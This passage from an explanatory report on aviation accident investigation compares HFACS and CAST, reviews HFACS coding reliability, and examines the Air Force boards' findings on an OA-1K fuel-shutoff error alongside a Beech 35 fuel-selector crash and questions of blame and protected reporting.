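| Question about the student | What kind of error was it, and what conditions preceded it? | What did he think he was holding, and what could have corrected him? |
| Question about the instructor | Was crew co-ordination poor? | Why did no information about the valve reach the rear seat? |
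| Question about designers and managers | Which supervisory or organisational failures apply? | What did they know about the controls, and how would a crew's complaint have reached them? |
| Result | Codes that analysts can count across hundreds of accidents | An explanation of why control failed at each level |
| Main weakness | A label can take the place of an explanation | It takes longer, and the results are hard to compare between accidents |

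HFACS prompts investigators to consider supervision and the organisation, which is valuable when they might otherwise just blame the crew. But most of its categories name a failure, so investigators look for somebody who fell short. In the OA-1K, every person and component may have met its specification while the combination was unsafe. CAST is better at finding such cases because it examines the links between the parts. An organisation could use CAST for the few accidents it studies in depth and HFACS to look for patterns across all its accidents.

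### How consistently coders apply HFACS

Counting codes across accidents is useful only if different people would choose the same codes for the same accident. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers from 2001 to 2014 and found that most reported acceptable agreement.

Burnham (2017), of the Air Force Safety Center, disputed this in a letter to the journal. The Defense Department's variant has nearly 150 detailed codes beneath its categories, and Burnham argued that high overall agreement came mostly from coders rejecting codes that plainly did not apply. If two coders each chose five of 149 codes and had none in common, they would still agree on the 139 codes that neither chose, which is 93% agreement. By Burnham's count, five of the six studies that had specifically examined agreement between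 coders found it inadequate. The Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 for this reason.

Scott Shappell, one of the reviewers, replied that the Department had added the detailed codes, which were not part of HFACS, and that cutting them would have been wiser than dropping the framework. Both arguments can be right, because the four levels and main categories may be reliable enough while the codes specific enough to help a designer are not.

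Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, tested the original categories on 125 safety professionals. After two days of training, each classified 95 causes from real accidents, then classified them again two weeks later. Agreement was acceptable overall, but not for five of the 19 categories, including skill-based errors and decision errors. The distinction between those two is close to the one between slips and mistakes, which matters for choosing a remedy. The participants also had an easier task than investigators, who have to identify the causes themselves.

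Cotter and Yesilbas (2018), in *An Attribute Agreement Method for HFACS Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment*, tested agreement under more realistic conditions. Three instructor pilots used the Defense Department's variant of HFACS to code 347 reports by Air Force accident boards. All three agreed on 72% of items at the end of their training, but on only 53% in a sample checked after they had coded the reports. Each pilot agreed with their own earlier choices 79% to 93% of the time, so most of the inconsistency was between pilots.

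Results from other settings are mixed. *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents* covers 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force and reports kappa values of 0.44 to 0.83 for the 18 categories, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011) found low agreement among military air traffic controllers and among human factors specialists, so expertise in the work or in human factors evidently does not ensure agreement by itself. After trials with simulated accident boards, *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system* (2011) suggested simplifying the Department's variant and adding a psychologist to the investigation.

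Researchers have also tried automating the coding. In *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (2025), the best language model reproduced the full set of HFACS codes for 19% of cases. Newer models would probably do better, but such tests measure agreement with human coders, who often disagree with each other.

Far fewer studies have measured whether investigators using CAST reach the same conclusions. The method leads them to ask different questions, but there is not yet enough evidence to say that it is more reliable.

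### The board's findings on the OA-1K

The Air Force published its accident board's report in June 2026. According to AFSOC, the board's president found that the student's unintended use of the fuel shutoff valve caused the accident. Three other factors contributed substantially: the student's task saturation, communication difficulties with ineffective crew co-ordination, and poor prioritisation after the engine failed.

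The third factor refers to the memorised steps for restarting the engine and, if that fails, turning the propeller blades edge-on to the wind so that the aircraft glides further. The board found that the crew had enough height to try these steps, but Air Force Times reports that the instructor concentrated on setting up the forced landing. At an assumed descent of 1,000 feet a minute, the crew would have had a little over two minutes from 2,300 feet. During that time, the instructor was looking for the wrong fault because the student stayed silent.

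All four findings concern the crew. The board described the hidden lever but, according to Air Data News, did not list it as a contributing factor, and it recommended no change to the cockpit. A reader could take this to mean that the board considered the layout acceptable.

The missing recommendation is no evidence of that, because this kind of board is not allowed to make recommendations. The U.S. Air Force's *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2019) bans accident reports from including recommendations, suggested corrective actions or mention of measures taken since the accident. The ban probably still applied after the crash, since USAFE-AFAFRICA's *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2020), the edition for units in Europe and Africa, was certified as current in November 2025. An accident board has a legal purpose, which is to produce a public account and preserve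 evidence for lawsuits, claims and disciplinary action.

Recommendations come from a separate safety board, which works first and passes its factual material to the accident board. Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* (2025) explains that the rest of the safety board's report, including its deliberations, may be used only to prevent accidents and stays within the Air Force. An accident that destroys an aircraft is in the most serious class, so a safety board should have examined the OA-1K crash, but the public would not know if it recommended moving the lever.

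Accident boards can criticise a design, so the ban does not explain why the layout is missing from the contributing factors. After a CV-22 tiltrotor accident, for example, AFSOC listed a "poorly designed" gear among the contributing factors. Under the Air Force rule, however, naming the lack of a specific remedy as a cause can amount to a disguised recommendation, so a cautious board president may be reluctant to mention a cockpit layout.

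Whether the layout was a cause or a contributing factor depends on the definitions. A cause is something without which the accident would not have happened. A contributing factor played an important role, but correcting it would not by itself have prevented the accident. The president needs a "preponderance of the evidence" to find either, meaning that the finding is more likely than not to be true.

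If the hidden lever makes the error R times as likely, one in every R such errors would have happened anyway, so the chance that the layout made the difference in a particular case is roughly (R − 1)/R. In the earlier estimates, SPAR-H gave an error probability of 0.057 with the hidden lever and 0.006 with a normal layout, which makes the chance about 90%. THERP gave 0.003 and 0.001, which makes it about 67%. Both are above 50%, so on these figures the hidden lever would count as a cause, as it would whenever it more than doubled the error probability.

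The calculation shows that the board should have explained why it left the layout out of the contributing factors. It does not prove the board wrong, because the ratios come from general tables and an analyst's ratings, and a president has to rely on evidence about this flight. The calculation also assumes that the hidden lever never prevents an error.

Under the Air Force's safety rules, the event that starts an accident need not be a cause if the crew could reasonably have been expected to recover with existing procedures. A safety board that agreed about the height available could therefore have named the omitted restart steps as the cause instead of the red handle. Anyone who collects causes from accident reports needs to know which definition of cause each board used.

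### A fuel selector without a placard

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on case CEN21LA151 describes a similar error. On 6 March 2021, two private pilots were flying a 1947 single-engine Beech 35 across Texas. One of them had just bought it and had flown the type for about 0.3 hours. When he switched to the auxiliary fuel tank, the engine stopped and did not restart. The aircraft came down through trees, killing the other pilot.

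The fuel selector is a rotating handle with four positions, for three tanks and "off". No fuel flows when the handle is between tank positions. Investigators found the handle between "off" and the left tank. They could not find the placard that should have shown the positions, or feel the clicks (detents) that should have marked them. Fourteen minutes before the crash, the new owner had texted the previous one to ask which position was the auxiliary tank.

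The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the crew's placing the selector between detents. It also listed three contributing factors. Two were features of the equipment, the missing placard and the lack of obvious detents, and the third was the crew's poor understanding of the selector.

The hazard had also been known for years. In 1998, after reports of engines stopping in this way, the manufacturer issued a bulletin about adding a placard. The FAA made the placard compulsory in 1999 but withdrew the order in 2000. The manufacturer called its bulletin mandatory, but the FAA does not require private owners to follow such bulletins. The investigators would not have found this history if they had looked only at the pilot's action.

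The NTSB's explanation is only probable. Investigators found all three fuel tanks empty and could not explain why, and the agency did not send anyone to the scene.

The comparison with the OA-1K is limited because the Beech lacked a placard that its handbook required, whereas the OA-1K's cockpit, as far as the published accounts show, was as its makers intended. Investigators can easily spot a missing part, but to criticise a layout that matches its drawings they have to argue that the drawings are wrong. An investigation that looks only for departures from a written standard will therefore tend to miss design faults.

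The institutions also work under different rules.

| | Air Force accident board | Air Force safety board | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Legal record | Prevention | Probable cause and prevention |
| Recommendations | Forbidden | Expected | Allowed |
| Published | Yes | Only the facts, through the accident board | Yes |
| Use in discipline | The evidence may be used | Protected material may not be used | The agency assigns no blame |

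### Returning the findings to the design

The Air Force's safety rules give good advice on writing findings and recommendations. Each finding is one sentence about one event or condition, in the active voice. For recommendations, investigators consider measures in much the same order as in the previous section, from design changes down to training and procedures, so that they do not just pick whatever is cheap and easy. They are not allowed to recommend reminding people to do their jobs properly. A recommendation should name the deficiency to correct and leave the solution to the engineers.

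The advice might produce the following when applied to the OA-1K. The requirements match those worked out earlier from the task analysis, which would have been available without a crash.

| Finding | Deficiency to correct |
|---|---|
| The Block 1 power lever partly hid the silver lever | The pilot cannot see the control that the check requires |
| The student turned the red handle during a routine check | One movement can stop the engine |
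| The engine did not recover when the student restored the fuel | A correction within five seconds comes too late |
| The instructor did not learn that the valve had closed | The rear seat gets no clear sign of a shutoff |
| The crew did not carry out the restart steps | The steps depend on memory during a forced landing |

Investigators also use the findings to update the earlier analyses. They could, for example, test the next version of the cockpit, and other controls in this one, with a scenario that combines a pilot new to the cockpit, a poor intercom and an instructor who does not know what has happened. The Air Force rules require investigators to find out whether the office responsible for the aircraft had already identified the hazard. If it had, somebody judged the risk acceptable, and that judgement needs to be reviewed. If not, the method used to search for errors missed the hazard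 and may have missed others.

Error rates estimated after an accident can be too high, because the accident determines which task people examine. Suppose an air force has 1,000 routine tasks, crews do each of them 1,000 times, and every attempt has a 0.0001 probability of a serious error. About 95 of the tasks will produce at least one error by chance. An analyst who studies one of those tasks and divides one error by 1,000 attempts will get 0.001, ten times the true figure. A fairer estimate would pool the task's record with those of similar tasks that had no accident.

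The same selection makes prediction look easier than it is. The valve check has become a good example of a foreseeable error because a pilot made it. As with the guide words, an analyst who knows the outcome also knows where to look, so finding the error again is weak evidence that a method works. A better test would be to give the cockpit drawings to analysts who have never heard of the crash and count how many other errors they rank above this one. Better still, the analysts could record predictions for other aircraft now and compare them with what crews later report.

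### Blame and accountability

Investigators depend on people telling them what happened, and people who expect punishment tend to keep quiet. In the monitoring example from the previous section, 5,000 valve checks should produce about 15 wrong reaches if the assumed error probability is right. Suppose crews make 60 but report only one in ten for fear of discipline. The organisation then sees six and concludes that the cockpit is safer than assumed.

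This is the main argument for protected reporting. *Fuel selector incorrectly installed*, from the British confidential reporting programme CHIRP, shows the kind of detail it can bring in. After repairs to an aircraft's undercarriage, someone had refitted the fuel selector handle 90 degrees out of position and with one of its two bolts missing, so turning it to the right wing tank closed the valve. Nobody could have fitted the handle wrongly with both bolts in place, so a designer can see that leaving out one bolt was enough to defeat the protection against incorrect fitting.

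Air Force safety investigators may promise confidentiality to a witness who is reluctant to talk, but may not offer it to every witness by default. Commanders may not use protected statements for discipline, from a reprimand to a delayed promotion. Witnesses who lie lose the protection for their whole statement.

Protecting the safety analysis keeps it inside the military. A civilian manufacturer with a similar fuel panel can read the four findings about the crew in the public report on the OA-1K accident, but not whatever the safety board concluded about the controls. The Air Force can remove identifying details from safety reports and share them more widely, though it acknowledges in its rules that a well-publicised accident may be impossible to disguise.

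There is also a serious case for sanctions, because some departures from the rules are deliberate and endanger others. Colleagues who follow the rules will resent an employer that ignores such violations, and injured people and bereaved families have a claim to an answer as well as to a safer design. The threat of punishment can deter someone who is weighing a risk, but it does little to prevent slips, because they are not deliberate. Punishing the OA-1K student would mainly discourage the next pilot from admitting a similar error.

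A common test of whether to blame someone for an error is to ask whether a competent colleague might have done the same in the same situation. If so, punishing the person who made the error leaves the problem in place for the next. Dekker objects that the person who judges this is usually a manager who knows the outcome and may have helped create the situation. Colleagues from outside the chain of command would have less of a conflict of interest, though they would also know the outcome.

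The Air Force's safety rules state that "cause does not imply blame", but also tell investigators not to name someone's action as a cause if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Anyone whose action is named can therefore infer that the investigators thought it unreasonable. Reports would be clearer if they listed every action that affected the outcome and left the question of reasonableness to a separate process.

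Under another of the rules, objects and publications should almost never count as causes, because the responsibility lies with whoever should have got them right. In the OA-1K case, an investigator following this rule would have to ask who approved the larger power lever, and whether that person could reasonably have known what it would hide. The rule also makes designers and managers answerable along with pilots. The same rules require every recommendation to have one office responsible for carrying it out, so somebody is accountable for the repair whether or not anyone is punished for the error.
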